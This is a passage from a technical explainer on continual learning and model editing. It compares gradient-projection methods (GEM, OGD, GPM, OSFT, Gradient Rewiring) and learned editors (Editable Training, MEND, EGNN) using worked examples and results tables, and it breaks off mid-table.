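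Protecting every logit requires storing one gradient per class for each example. Farajtabar and colleagues store only the gradient for the right class, which worked slightly better in their tests, and they do so for only 200 examples per task. Protecting only the right class's logit does not fully protect the answer, because another logit can still overtake it. On the question about losing weight, FLAN-T5's answer would still have changed if the logit for "Not" had risen by more than 0.07, even with the logit for "Duplicates" held fixed.

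Stored gradients usually overlap, so OGD first converts them into mutually orthogonal vectors by the Gram–Schmidt procedure. Each new vector is a gradient u_i minus its components along the vectors already stored, and every later update g loses its component along each of them:

v_i = u_i − Σ_{j<i} (u_i · v_j / ‖v_j‖²) v_j

g̃ = g − Σ_i (g · v_i / ‖v_i‖²) v_i

With three parameters, orthogonalizing the gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) gives the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the components of a correction gradient (−3, 4, 2) along these vectors leaves (0, 0, 2). Subtracting its components along the two original gradients instead would leave (−0.5, 3.5, 2), which is not orthogonal to either gradient.

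After five digit-classification tasks with shuffled pixels, OGD's accuracy averaged 88.4%, compared with 89.4% for A-GEM and 79.6% for plain training. On the first task, OGD's accuracy was 79.5% and A-GEM's was 85.5%.

### Equality in place of inequality

GEM requires that g̃ · g_r be at least zero, whereas OGD requires that g̃ · v_i equal zero. The methods differ when a correction would also help the retained data. Suppose g_r is still (1, 0), but g_c is now (3, 4) instead of (−3, 4). With a learning rate of 0.1, GEM takes the full step, and the retained loss falls by 0.3. If OGD has stored the direction (1, 0), it still reduces the gradient to (0, 4). The estimated progress on the correction is then 1.6 instead of 2.5, and the retained loss does not improve.

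An equality constraint prevents the cancellation that made the averaged constraint unreliable. Loss gradients of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) average to zero, but both lie along the same direction, so storing that direction protects both examples.

It also makes deadlock more likely. In a two-parameter network, GEM with retained gradients (1, 0) and (0, −1) completely blocks a quarter of all possible correction directions. OGD blocks every update if it stores the same two directions, because they span the whole parameter space.

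### When orthogonal updates prevent forgetting

OGD computes its stored gradients once, but the true gradients change as the weights move. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that OGD is robust to forgetting in the regime where the neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training. In that regime the outputs are a linear function of the parameters:

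z(x; θ + Δ) = z(x; θ) + J(x)Δ

J(x) never changes, so updates orthogonal to its rows leave the outputs on x unchanged, however many steps training takes. Even then, the protection covers only examples whose gradients are weighted sums of the stored ones. Bennani and colleagues add that changes in the kernel matter for OGD in practice. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) analyses OGD on a sequence of linear regression tasks and calls storing the full set of gradients prohibitive in deep learning.

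Lamers, Vidal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Clustering-Based Domain-Incremental Learning* that A-GEM avoids stale gradients by recomputing them from stored examples. Staleness could explain why OGD did worse than A-GEM on the oldest digit task. It is probably not the only cause of OGD's forgetting, because longer training increased forgetting about as much with GEM, which also uses fresh gradients. On a sequence of ten shuffled-digit tasks, going from one pass over each task to five increased forgetting from 6 to 14 points with OGD and from 7 to 15 with GEM.

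OGD is better suited to a single correction than to a long sequence, because the weights start where the gradients were accurate and move only a short way. But storing the gradients takes a lot of memory. Each gradient contains one number per parameter, so in Farajtabar and colleagues' digit network it takes about 114 times as much space as the image it came from. For a language model with a billion parameters, 200 gradients would contain 200 billion numbers. Lamers and colleagues keep the number of stored gradients constant by grouping similar ones into clusters and discarding the less informative members.

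### Protecting a layer's inputs

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a much smaller store by looking at one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give the output y = Wx. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

∇_W L = δ xᵀ

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Each row of this matrix is a multiple of x. For a batch, the gradient is a sum of such matrices, so every row lies in the span of the inputs. If the rows of an update ΔW are orthogonal to a stored input x_r, then ΔW x_r = 0 and

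(W + ΔW) x_r = W x_r

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its answer is whichever output is larger. The rows of W are (1, 0) and (1, −1). The retained input x_r = (1, 1) gives the output (1, 0), so the answer is the first output. The input to be corrected, x_c = (3, 1), gives (3, 2), but the target is (2, 4). If the loss is half the squared error, δ is the output minus the target, or (1, −2). The gradient δ x_cᵀ therefore has the rows (3, 1) and (−6, −2).

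At a learning rate of 0.1, one plain step changes the output on x_c to (2, 4), exactly the target. It also changes the output on x_r from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which flips the retained answer.

Projection removes the part of each row that lies along (1, 1), leaving the rows (1, −1) and (−2, 2). Multiplying these by x_r gives (0, 0), so the retained output stays at (1, 0). The output on x_c moves only to (2.8, 2.4) after one step, but a second projected step takes it to (2.64, 2.72), where the second answer scores higher. Each projected step moves this output a fifth as far as a plain step would, because the squared cosine between the two inputs is 0.8 and GEM's 1 − cos² rule applies here to inputs instead of gradients.

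The argument uses no first-order approximation, so it holds for steps of any length. It also extends through the network, because if the first layer's outputs for a stored example do not change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on up to the final answer. The drawback is that Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) fixes what every layer computes for the old data, when only the final outputs need to stay the same. AlphaEdit and other null-space editors for language models rely on the same condition, ΔW x_r = 0.

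### How many directions to keep

The inputs from a whole task usually span nearly every direction, though many of them only faintly. After each task, Saha and colleagues pass 100 to 300 of its examples through the network and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors this matrix as

R = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are orthogonal directions in the input space. Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the data lies along each direction. GPM keeps the smallest number k of leading directions for which

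σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≥ ε (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1. The first direction accounts for 90.9% of the total and the first two for 99.1%, so a threshold ε of 0.97 keeps two directions. Saha and colleagues used thresholds between 0.95 and 1. For each later task, they remove the part of R that the stored directions already cover, decompose the rest and add the new directions to the store. A higher threshold protects the old tasks better but leaves fewer directions for learning new ones.

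The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over all the tasks, with backward transfer in percentage points in brackets.

| Method | Ten shuffled-digit tasks | CIFAR-100, ten tasks | Mini-ImageNet, 20 tasks | Five different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 82.6 (−14) | – | – | – |
| GEM | 83.4 (−15) | – | – | – |
| A-GEM | 83.6 (−14) | 64.0 (−15) | 57.2 (−12) | 84.0 (−12) |
| Replay | 87.2 (−11) | 71.7 (−6) | 58.9 (−7) | 88.3 (−4) |
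| EWC | 90.0 (−4) | 68.8 (−2) | 52.0 (−12) | 88.6 (−4) |
| GPM | 93.9 (−3) | 72.5 (0) | 60.4 (0) | 91.2 (−1) |
| Training on all tasks together | 96.7 | 79.6 | 69.5 | 91.5 |

On the digits, GPM also stored about 430,000 numbers, roughly 400 times fewer than OGD, and trained in 245 seconds, compared with 1,658 for OGD and 259 for replay. GPM stores at most n² numbers for a layer with n inputs. For a square weight matrix, this equals the size of the matrix, so a full store for a large language model would be comparable in size to a second copy of many of its weights.

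The near-zero forgetting in the last three columns depended partly on the set-up. Each task had its own unconstrained output layer, and the network knew which task each test image belonged to. A corrected answer normally has to share its output layer with the retained ones. When Saha and colleagues trained a network on one digit at a time with a shared output layer and no task labels, GPM reached 70.7% accuracy with 26 points of forgetting, while a method that replayed artificially generated digits reached 81.8%. The researchers concluded that some replay is probably unavoidable in that setting.

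### Running out of free directions

The second layer of the network for shuffled digits has 100 inputs and therefore 100 directions. The first task used 60 of them, and the next five used 22, 11, 4, 2 and 1. After that, GPM could not change the layer, and the network had to learn the last four tasks with its other layers. After all ten tasks, the first layer had used 543 of its 784 directions. Unrelated tasks fill the store faster. After five different datasets, 78% of the available space was closed to updates, and Saha and colleagues warn that no new learning is possible once the store is full.

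Sequential editing uses up directions in the same way if later corrections must not undo earlier ones. A language model processes a separate vector for every token, so protecting a ten-token example can take up to ten directions in each layer. In *Harmonizing the Past, Present, and Future*, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to delay running out of directions in language models by confining each task's updates to particular regions of the weights, which reserves capacity for later tasks.

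### Reading the directions from the weights

GPM needs examples from the old data at least once, but a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded language model may never have had its training data. *Sculpting Subspaces*, by Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), takes the protected directions from the pretrained weights instead. They called the method orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) in the 2026 conference version.

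OSFT applies SVD to each weight matrix, W = U Σ Vᵀ, and protects the directions with the largest singular values. Here a singular value measures how strongly the layer amplifies an input along the matching column of V. The columns of U are the corresponding output directions. If U_h and V_h hold the protected columns and G is the gradient for a new task, the update uses

G̃ = G − U_h U_hᵀ G V_h V_hᵀ

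Nayak and colleagues offer two ways to set how much to protect. The adaptive version protects more in layers whose outputs resemble their inputs, as measured on samples from the previous task. On average it protects 80% of a layer's singular directions. The other version needs no retained data and protects a fraction (i − 1)/n of the directions during task i of n. That fraction is zero for the first task, so this schedule would not protect a pretrained model during a single correction, and the engineer would have to choose a fraction instead. Red Hat, which includes OSFT in its Training Hub software, suggested in July 2026 starting with about 70% of the model protected.

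The formula is weaker than GPM's condition because it removes only the part of the gradient that lies in both protected subspaces. Suppose W has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and OSFT protects the direction with the singular value of 10. For the earlier gradient with rows (3, 1) and (−6, −2), the formula changes only the 3 to zero. The input (1, 0) lies along the protected direction, but a step at a learning rate of 0.1 still raises its second output by 0.6. GPM would set the gradient's first column to zero and leave both outputs for this input unchanged. In a square matrix with 70% of its directions protected, OSFT's formula blocks 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the possible weight changes.

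Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes a version that freezes the leading singular components and trains the others with projected gradients. If this version projects both the input and output vectors, it is stricter than the formula and keeps the outputs for protected inputs fixed.

In Nayak and colleagues' tests, OSFT retained earlier tasks far better than plain fine-tuning. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over the tasks. O-LoRA trains a small set of added weights for each task and pushes these sets to be orthogonal. TRACE is a sequence of eight tasks, including code, arithmetic and questions in several languages.

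| Method | T5-Large, 5 tasks | T5-Large, 15 tasks | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 | 23.0 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 | – |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 | 41.3 |
| OSFT | 75.9 | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| Training on all tasks together | 80.0 | 76.5 | 52.3 |

On TRACE, backward transfer was +7.1 points with OSFT and −8.3 with plain fine-tuning. On tests of abilities the model had before the sequence, scores after OSFT rose on four general tests, including MMLU (46.6% to 47.7%), but fell from 40.2% to 34.2% on a set of hard reasoning problems and from 26.1% to 7.7% on grade-school mathematics. Nayak and colleagues nevertheless describe the retention of reasoning as exceptional. Red Hat's article illustrates forgetting with a fall in mathematics from 29% to 2% under ordinary fine-tuning, but does not mention the large drop under OSFT.

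### Whether large singular values mark what matters

Nayak and colleagues use curvature to justify which directions they protect. If an update of squared length c avoids the directions in which the old loss curves most, that loss rises by at most ½ λ c, where λ is the greatest curvature among the unprotected directions. Finding the high-curvature directions in a large model takes too much computation, so they use the leading singular directions of the weights instead, citing a 2023 study that found the two to be correlated. The bound is not guaranteed to hold when the singular directions are used.

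Singular values depend only on the weights, so a direction with a small singular value may still be one that the retained inputs use. Suppose the retained inputs to the matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 all resemble (0, 5). They lie along the weaker direction, which OSFT does not protect, so fine-tuning could change every output they produce. GPM would protect that direction because these inputs use it.

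Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if earlier data lie mostly along the leading directions. To check this, they measured how strongly old inputs aligned with each singular direction of one matrix in the language model Granite 8B, without multiplying by the singular value. The first three directions scored 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and the scores continued to fall. This supports the assumption for that matrix only, and the model has several matrices in each of its 40 layers.

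They also deleted weak directions from the model to see whether performance depended on them. In one type of matrix, removing the weakest 10% lowered the average benchmark score in nine of twelve trials. These deletions test the assumption only indirectly, because fine-tuning can shrink or enlarge a weak direction, and enlarging it may amplify inputs that the layer previously suppressed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, tested OSFT on four newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model on the TRACE tasks in three orders. OSFT ended with a lower average score than plain fine-tuning in nine of the twelve runs, and it scored below 6% on grade-school mathematics in eleven of them.

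These failures may not be due to the singular directions alone. Wang and colleagues used general text instead of samples from the previous task to set how much of each layer to protect, and they trained for five passes instead of the one that Nayak and colleagues used. OSFT is sensitive to the amount of protection, and halving the protection settings cut its accuracy on five tasks from 79.6% to 51.5% in Nayak and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues were also proposing a competing method. Still, an engineer can't assume that OSFT's results on LLaMA-2 will carry over to another model.

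The same experiments give better evidence that singular values carry some information. PiSSA and MiLoRA both train a small part of each weight matrix, but PiSSA starts from the largest singular components and MiLoRA from the smallest. MiLoRA preserved more grade-school mathematics ability in ten of the twelve runs. When Wang and colleagues extended both methods to every linear layer of Llama 3 8B, the mathematics score was 3.6% with PiSSA and 41.6% with MiLoRA. This may be partly because PiSSA starts from larger numbers, so the same learning rate can change the weights more. MiLoRA was not reliably safe, though. In one run on Gemma 2 9B, it scored 5.5%, compared with 55.0% for PiSSA.

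Wang and colleagues' own method scores each pair of singular directions by how much changing it would disturb the layer's outputs on old inputs:

C = σ² [(vᵀ M v) ‖p‖² + qᵀ M q]

Here σ is the singular value and v is the input direction. The vectors p and q are the changes that the new task's gradient would make to the output and input directions, and M is the average of x xᵀ over old inputs x. A large singular value raises the score, and so do old inputs that lie along v or q. The score combines OSFT's information about the weights with GPM's information about the data.

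On Llama 3 8B, they trained the same number of direction pairs in each layer, choosing pairs with high, medium or low estimated damage if changed. The mathematics score afterwards was 2.7% for the high-damage pairs, 44.1% for the medium and 51.4% for the low. Because the original training data were unavailable, they estimated M from 20,000 web texts and 10,000 Python files. The method needs no labels or examples from earlier tasks, but it can underestimate the damage from changing directions that the model uses mainly for material missing from this sample.

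## Preparing a network or an editor before errors appear

Projection works on the trained network as it is, removing the harmful part of each update. Extra training before any error appears can instead make later corrections less harmful. This training can adjust the network itself, a separate editor that transforms the correction gradient, or a small attached network where all the corrections are made.

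### Rehearsing corrections during training

The method that Sinitsin and colleagues call Editable Training, and later papers call ENN, rehearses a correction at every training step. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it draws a training image x_c and a random label y_c, then takes up to ten gradient steps to make the network give that label. The steps lower

l_e = max_y log p(y|x_c) − log p(y_c|x_c)

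and stop when l_e reaches zero, which happens once no other label is more probable than y_c. If the network gives a wrong label 60% and the target 30%, l_e is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Let θ̂ be the parameters after the rehearsal. Training minimises

L_base(θ) + c_edit max(0, l_e(θ̂)) + c_loc E_x KL(p(·|x, θ) ‖ p(·|x, θ̂))

L_base is the ordinary loss before any correction. The next term is positive only if the rehearsal ran out of steps. The last term, the locality loss, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over ordinary inputs. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The constants c_edit and c_loc set the balance among the three terms.

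The training then discards the rehearsed correction and updates θ to reduce the total, which requires differentiating through the correction. For a single step of size α, a small change dθ in the starting parameters changes the corrected ones by

dθ̂ = (I − α H_e) dθ

where I is the identity matrix and H_e is the Hessian of l_e. The H_e term is there because moving θ also changes the correction gradient. Projection has to work with whatever g_c the network produces, whereas Editable Training looks for parameters at which g_c already does little harm.

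The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero when θ̂ equals θ, so for small corrections the locality loss depends only on curvature. It can therefore penalise harmful directions even when g_r is zero. But it protects nearly tied answers poorly. With two possible answers, a correction that moves the preferred one from 52% to 48% changes the network's answer but adds only about 0.003 to the divergence. Moving a confident answer from 99% to 90% doesn't change the network's answer but adds 0.07, more than 20 times as much.

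### Success and drawdown on images and translations

Sinitsin and colleagues compared networks prepared this way with their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. In the table, "RMSProp" is an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The "third block" is one of four groups of layers, and "weak" and "strong" mean c_loc values of 0.01 and 0.1.

| Preparation | Correction method | Error before correction | Drawdown | Success rate |
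|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient descent, all layers | 6.30% | 3.80 | 98.8% |
| None | RMSProp, third block | 6.30% | 1.77 | 100% |
| None | RMSProp with EWC, third block | 6.30% | 1.24 | 98.1% |
| Weak locality loss | Gradient descent, all layers | 6.34% | 1.42 | 100% |
| Weak locality loss | RMSProp, third block | 6.31% | 0.86 | 100% |
| Strong locality loss | RMSProp, third block | 7.19% | 0.65 | 100% |

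Without any preparation, changing the update rule and the choice of layers to update more than halved the drawdown. Preparation then halved it again. The strong locality loss was a poor tradeoff because it reduced the drawdown by another 0.21 points per correction but permanently added 0.88 points to the error rate. Rehearsal also made training about 2.5 times slower, even when the corrections changed only the third block.

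For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they fine-tuned existing networks instead of training new ones. For L_base, they used the divergence from the original network's predictions. Each correction changed either an existing block or a new layer added near the output. The table gives the drawdown across 1,000 corrections to random labels, at least 99.8% of which succeeded in every set-up.

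| Training before the corrections | Part corrected | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Third block | 3.89 | 5.20 |
| None | New layer, random weights | 9.18 | 9.05 |
| Matching the original predictions | New layer | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| Matching, with rehearsals | Third block | 3.78 | 4.47 |
| Matching, with rehearsals | New layer | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Rehearsal barely helped the existing block, perhaps because the block's learning rate was a hundredth of the new layer's. Much of the new layer's improvement came just from training it to match the original predictions.

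Sinitsin and colleagues also corrected 1,000 natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify, this time using their true labels. These corrections did less damage than random, mostly false labels. After matching alone, the drawdown for ResNet-18 was 1.62 points, compared with 2.80 for random labels. Rehearsing on random labels reduced the drawdown to 0.31, and rehearsing on wrong labels that the network ranked about as highly as it ranks the true labels of hard photographs reduced it to 0.15. Rehearsing on 6,500 actual hard photographs did no better (0.17), so a developer may not need to collect real errors in advance.

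They also checked whether a correction carried over to the most similar image they could find. The network gave that image the new label about 86% of the time, which is good only if the two images show the same kind of object.

In German-to-English translation, a correction counted as successful if the target translation became more probable than every alternative considered. All corrections succeeded, with or without preparation. At the same learning rate, preparation cut the average loss of BLEU, a standard translation score, from 0.76 to 0.35 points, and it left the score before correction at about 34.8. The targets were sampled from a normally trained model of the same kind, so they were probably easier to teach than a translation the model would never have produced.

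### How MEND transforms a gradient

Editable Training changes the network before errors appear. MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead trains a small editor to turn the correction gradient into a better update, without changing the network beforehand.

The obvious design for an editor, which takes a layer's whole gradient and returns a whole update, would be far too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so even a linear map from its gradient to an update would need about 280 trillion parameters.

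MEND avoids this by using the rank-one form δ xᵀ that also underlies Gradient Projection Memory. For one token, the layer's input x and the output gradient δ contain 8,192 numbers between them and determine the whole table. MEND's editor takes this pair and returns a new pair, x̃ and δ̃, and the layer's weights become

W_new = W − α δ̃ x̃ᵀ

with a learned step size α. A linear map between such pairs needs only 67 million numbers, and MEND reduces this further with low-rank matrices. For an answer with several tokens, it transforms each token's pair and adds up the results.

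The earlier two-input layer illustrates what an editor could learn. The retained input was (1, 1), the input to be corrected was x_c = (3, 1), and δ was (1, −2). Projection replaced x_c with (1, −1), which protected the retained output but moved the output for x_c only a fifth of the way to its target in one step. An editor that returned x̃ = (5, −5) and left δ unchanged would protect the retained output equally well, because x̃ is also orthogonal to (1, 1). At the same learning rate of 0.1, it would move the output for x_c from (3, 2) all the way to the target (2, 4) in one step. A trained editor must infer such a replacement from x and δ alone, because it doesn't have access to the retained inputs when it makes a correction.

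MEND learns from many practice corrections, each with a rewording x′ of the corrected input and an unrelated input x_u. Training adjusts only the editor and minimises

−c log p(y_c|x′, θ̂) + KL(p(·|x_u, θ) ‖ p(·|x_u, θ̂))

where c is a weight. The first term rewards corrections that carry over to rewordings, which Editable Training does not explicitly do. The second is the locality loss. It requires the whole set of output probabilities on unrelated inputs to stay the same, so it also penalises a change that leaves the most probable answer in place. As in Editable Training, it gives little protection to near-ties.

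Training the editor takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with over 10 billion parameters, and each correction after that is fast. The editor can work well for single corrections, as it did in Jin and Ren's tests on FLAN-T5.

MEND is less suitable for graph networks. Jiang and colleagues point out that it would have to store the features of the whole graph at every layer. The gradient for one corrected node also combines contributions from its neighbours, so it is generally no longer rank-one in the earlier layers.

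### EGNN's attached network

Liu and colleagues designed EGNN (Editable Graph Neural Network) to account for how message passing spreads a correction. In their analysis of a one-layer network with two classes, correcting node c changes the logit of another node i in proportion to the inner product x_i · x_c of their features, and the KL divergence on node i grows with the square of that product. (Their final formula omits the square.) Message passing increases these products because it makes the features of linked nodes more alike.

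Suppose two publications share no words and have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their inner product is zero, so correcting a one-layer MLP's prediction for one leaves its prediction for the other unchanged. If the publications cite each other and have no other links, a GCN averages both to (0.5, 0.5). Both then get the same prediction, so any correction to one changes the other equally.

EGNN keeps the averaging for prediction but not for correction. It freezes the trained graph network, computes its output h_v for each node v, and adds the output of a small MLP that receives only the node's own features:

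output for node v = h_v + g_Φ(x_v)

Before any correction, Liu and colleagues briefly train the MLP's weights Φ on the classification loss plus a KL penalty for departing from h_v. To correct the prediction for a node, they update Φ until the combined output is right. Unlike ENN and MEND, EGNN does not train on sample corrections in advance. It relies on the frozen part of the network to preserve its other predictions.

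The table gives the drawdown after one correction, averaged over 50 corrections. A dash means that the method ran out of memory.

| Dataset | GCN with ENN | GCN with EGNN | GraphSAGE with ENN | GraphSAGE with EGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.24 | 1.80 | 53.44 | 0.55 |
| Amazon Computers | 72.36 | 2.32 | 65.94 | 2.72 |
| Amazon Photo | 77.07 | 2.39 | 79.24 | 1.83 |
| Coauthor-CS | 89.43 | −0.17 | 81.45 | −0.01 |
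| Flickr | 25.38 | 6.34 | 20.31 | 5.12 |
| Reddit | 84.36 | 1.03 | 90.68 | 0.05 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 53.62 | 2.67 | 47.61 | 0.64 |
| ogbn-products | – | 0.81 | – | 0.17 |

On Amazon Photo, plain gradient descent lowered accuracy by 65 points for the GCN and 6.8 for an ordinary MLP, compared with 2.4 for EGNN. EGNN probably does better than the MLP because its attached network has to outweigh the frozen output before an answer changes.

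EGNN's corrections succeeded at least 94% of the time in these tests, but Jiang and colleagues later reported lower rates. With a GCN, only 78% succeeded on Amazon Computers and 77% on Amazon Photo, although a form of their gradient rewiring raised both rates to 100%. Their drawdowns for EGNN alone, about 0.75 points on each dataset, are smaller than those in the original tests, partly because a failed correction may change little.

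To test whether correcting one node also helps with others, Liu and colleagues trained graph networks with false labels on 10% of one class's training nodes, then corrected one of those nodes. Accuracy on the whole class rose substantially. On Flickr, that accuracy had started below 5%, and making the class more likely for every node would also have raised it.

EGNN corrected nodes 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as plain gradient descent, because the MLP needs no information from the rest of the graph. Its protection weakened as corrections accumulated. For GraphSAGE on ogbn-arxiv, the drawdown grew from 0.64 points after one correction to as much as 20 points during a sequence of corrections. Chameleon's *GNNs Also Deserve Editing, and They Need It More Than Once (SEED-GNN)* (2025) describes a follow-up that adds measures against overfitting to make repeated corrections practical.

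### Why ENN collapsed on graphs

ENN lost 52 to 89 points of accuracy on the four small graphs, but Liu and colleagues found that most of its accuracy was already gone after the preparation, before any corrections were made. These losses are therefore not good evidence that rehearsal makes corrections more harmful.

| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | After preparation | After one correction |
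|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 89.4% | 32.0% | 37.2% |
| GCN, Amazon Photo | 93.8% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| GCN, Coauthor-CS | 94.4% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 86.6% | 32.0% | 33.2% |
| GraphSAGE, Amazon Computers | 82.8% | 7.0% | 16.9% |
| GraphSAGE, Amazon Photo | 94.3% | 4.6% | 15.1% |

The corrections themselves raised average accuracy in every row. Both networks fell to exactly 32.0% on Cora, as they would if they had started putting every publication in the same class.

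Liu and colleagues blame ENN's design, which they say moves every example closer to the boundary between classes to make corrections easy. The objective does allow a bad solution of this kind. If a network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, a tiny step can make any class the most probable. The KL divergence hardly changes, even if the same step changes the answer for every other input. Only L_base penalises such a network.

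But on images, L_base was enough to prevent this, and with the weak locality loss the error rate barely changed. Sinitsin and colleagues had warned that large values of c_edit and c_loc could sacrifice accuracy. Liu and colleagues do not give the values they used, and they prepared the graph networks for only a few steps. A poor balance between the terms is therefore a more likely cause than rehearsal itself. Since the prepared networks were already useless, we can't tell from the experiment whether a well-prepared graph network would be safe to correct.

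Jiang and colleagues give the same ENN figures in 2024, so their table does not independently confirm them. The table also lists the GCN's ENN results again as the MLP's. On Cora, those results imply a starting accuracy of 89.4%, but the MLP started at about 72%.

### MEND after 3,000 corrections

MEND failed when Ikram and colleagues used it to make 3,000 corrections to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of three datasets. The edited model got none of the corrected questions right, and its MMLU score fell from 69.5% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

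An editor that makes good single corrections can still produce a poor series of them, because the locality loss covers only one correction to the original network. Under the quadratic approximation, the divergence grows with the square of the total displacement. If one correction adds 0.0001, then 3,000 in unrelated directions add about 0.3, but 3,000 in the same direction would add 900, far beyond the range where the approximation holds. The objective does not stop the editor from using the same few directions every time. If the corrections are sequential, the editor also receives gradients from a network increasingly unlike the one it was trained on.

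Making all the corrections at once avoids the second problem but not the first. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used MEND this way on the language model GPT-J, combining the gradients for 10,000 corrections and passing them through the editor together. This took 98 seconds, while ROME, which made its corrections one at a time, took more than 12 hours. The editor came from an earlier study, so it had not been trained specifically for this experiment.

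The score of zero is still weak evidence against learned editors in general. MEMIT, a method designed for thousands of simultaneous corrections, also scored almost zero in Ikram and colleagues' comparison. MEND's scores on all five tests of general ability were identical after each of the three sets of corrections, which suggests that the model had broken down completely, regardless of the corrections. Plain fine-tuning did better, with 47% of the corrected answers right on one dataset and an almost unchanged MMLU score, so at this scale MEND's transformation did more harm than using the unmodified gradient. An editor trained on long series of corrections, with a locality loss on their combined effect, would be a fairer test of learned editing.

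## Gradient Rewiring for a single corrected node

Jiang and colleagues proposed Gradient Rewiring (GRE) to limit the damage they measured. GRE applies projection when correcting one misclassified node. Unlike Editable Training and EGNN, it requires no extra training beforehand. It computes the gradient of the average loss on the training nodes once, before the correction, and stores it. At every step, it compares the corrected node's gradient with the stored one and removes any conflict.

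### From two limits to one projection

Write θ₀ for the parameters before the correction, θ′ for those after it, and f_θ(x_i) for the class scores that the network gives training node i. Jiang and colleagues look for the θ′ with the lowest loss on the corrected node, subject to

L_r(θ′) ≤ L_r(θ₀)

‖ mean over i of (f_θ′(x_i) − f_θ₀(x_i)) ‖² ≤ δ′

The training loss may not rise, and the average class scores on the training nodes may change only by an amount that δ′ sets.

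A correction usually takes only a few steps, so Gradient Rewiring replaces the loss on the corrected node and the training loss with first-order approximations. A step θ′ = θ₀ − α g̃, with step size α, lowers the loss on the corrected node by about α (g_c · g̃). For a g̃ of fixed length, this reduction is greatest when g̃ is as close as possible to g_c. The limit on the training loss becomes g_r · g̃ ≥ 0, as in GEM.

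The limit on the class scores loses most of its content along the way. Let J be the table of gradients of the average scores, with one column for each class. A step changes those scores by about −α Jᵀ g̃, which depends on the step's direction. The derivation then uses the inequality

‖Jᵀ g̃‖² ≤ ‖J‖² ‖g̃‖²

where ‖J‖ is the most that J can stretch any vector. Since ‖J‖ is a constant, only the length of g̃ remains to be limited. A penalty on the left-hand side would instead have discouraged movement in the directions that change the scores, much as Orthogonal Gradient Descent does. It would still have allowed opposite changes to cancel, because the limit applies to the mean over all training nodes.

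The remaining problem is

minimise ½ ‖g̃ − g_c‖² + ½ λ ‖g̃‖² subject to g_r · g̃ ≥ 0

where λ is the weight of the length penalty. GEM's dual problem has one unknown for each constraint, so here it has a single unknown, v:

v = max(0, −(g_c · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²)

g̃ = (g_c + v g_r) / (1 + λ)

If g_c = (−3, 4) and g_r = (1, 0), then v = 3. The update g̃ is (0, 4) when λ = 0 and (0, 2) when λ = 1. Raising λ shrinks the update without changing its direction, so in plain gradient descent it has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

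When λ is 0, the formula is the same as A-GEM's, but A-GEM recomputes g_r at every step. Jiang and colleagues discuss Orthogonal Gradient Descent and Gradient Projection Memory as related work, but not GEM or A-GEM.

### A sign error in the printed update

The paper prints the solution with a minus sign, as (g_c − v g_r) / (1 + λ). In the example, this gives (−6, 4), which doubles the conflicting component instead of removing it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the retained loss would rise by an estimated 0.6, compared with 0.3 for an unprotected step and zero for the correct formula.

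The minus sign contradicts both the relation between g̃ and v stated just before it and the paper's description of the method in words. It also appears in the algorithm for GRE and remains in the version published at NeurIPS 2024. The algorithm for the extended method, GRE+, has the correct plus sign. It is unclear from the printed formulas which sign the GRE experiments used.

### GRE+ and its separate constraints

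GRE protects only the average training loss, so GRE+ splits the training nodes into K groups, stores a gradient g_k for each and requires g_k · g̃ ≥ 0 for every group. This is the same problem as in GEM, with groups of nodes in place of earlier tasks. A standard solver finds the K unknowns. Jiang and colleagues tried one, two, three and five groups.

As in GEM, separate constraints protect examples whose gradients would cancel in an average, as long as those examples are in different groups. With real data, each group contains many nodes. Jiang and colleagues describe using 20 training nodes per class, so the eight classes of Amazon Photo give 160 nodes, or 32 in each of five groups. They assign nodes to groups at random, so the group averages will tend to be similar, and gradients can still cancel within each group. Grouping nodes by class might protect them better, since Sinitsin and colleagues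 found that most of the damage from their image edits affected the edited image's original class. Using more groups did not always help, as five groups gave a larger drawdown than two or three on ogbn-arxiv.

### Drawdown after one correction

The table gives the mean drawdown in percentage points over 50 separate corrections, after fixing some apparent errors in the printed results.

| Dataset | GCN, plain descent | GCN, GRE | GCN, GRE+ | GraphSAGE, plain descent | GraphSAGE, GRE | GraphSAGE, GRE+ |
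|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5.03 | 4.02 | 0.56 | 4.54 | 3.36 | 0.41 |
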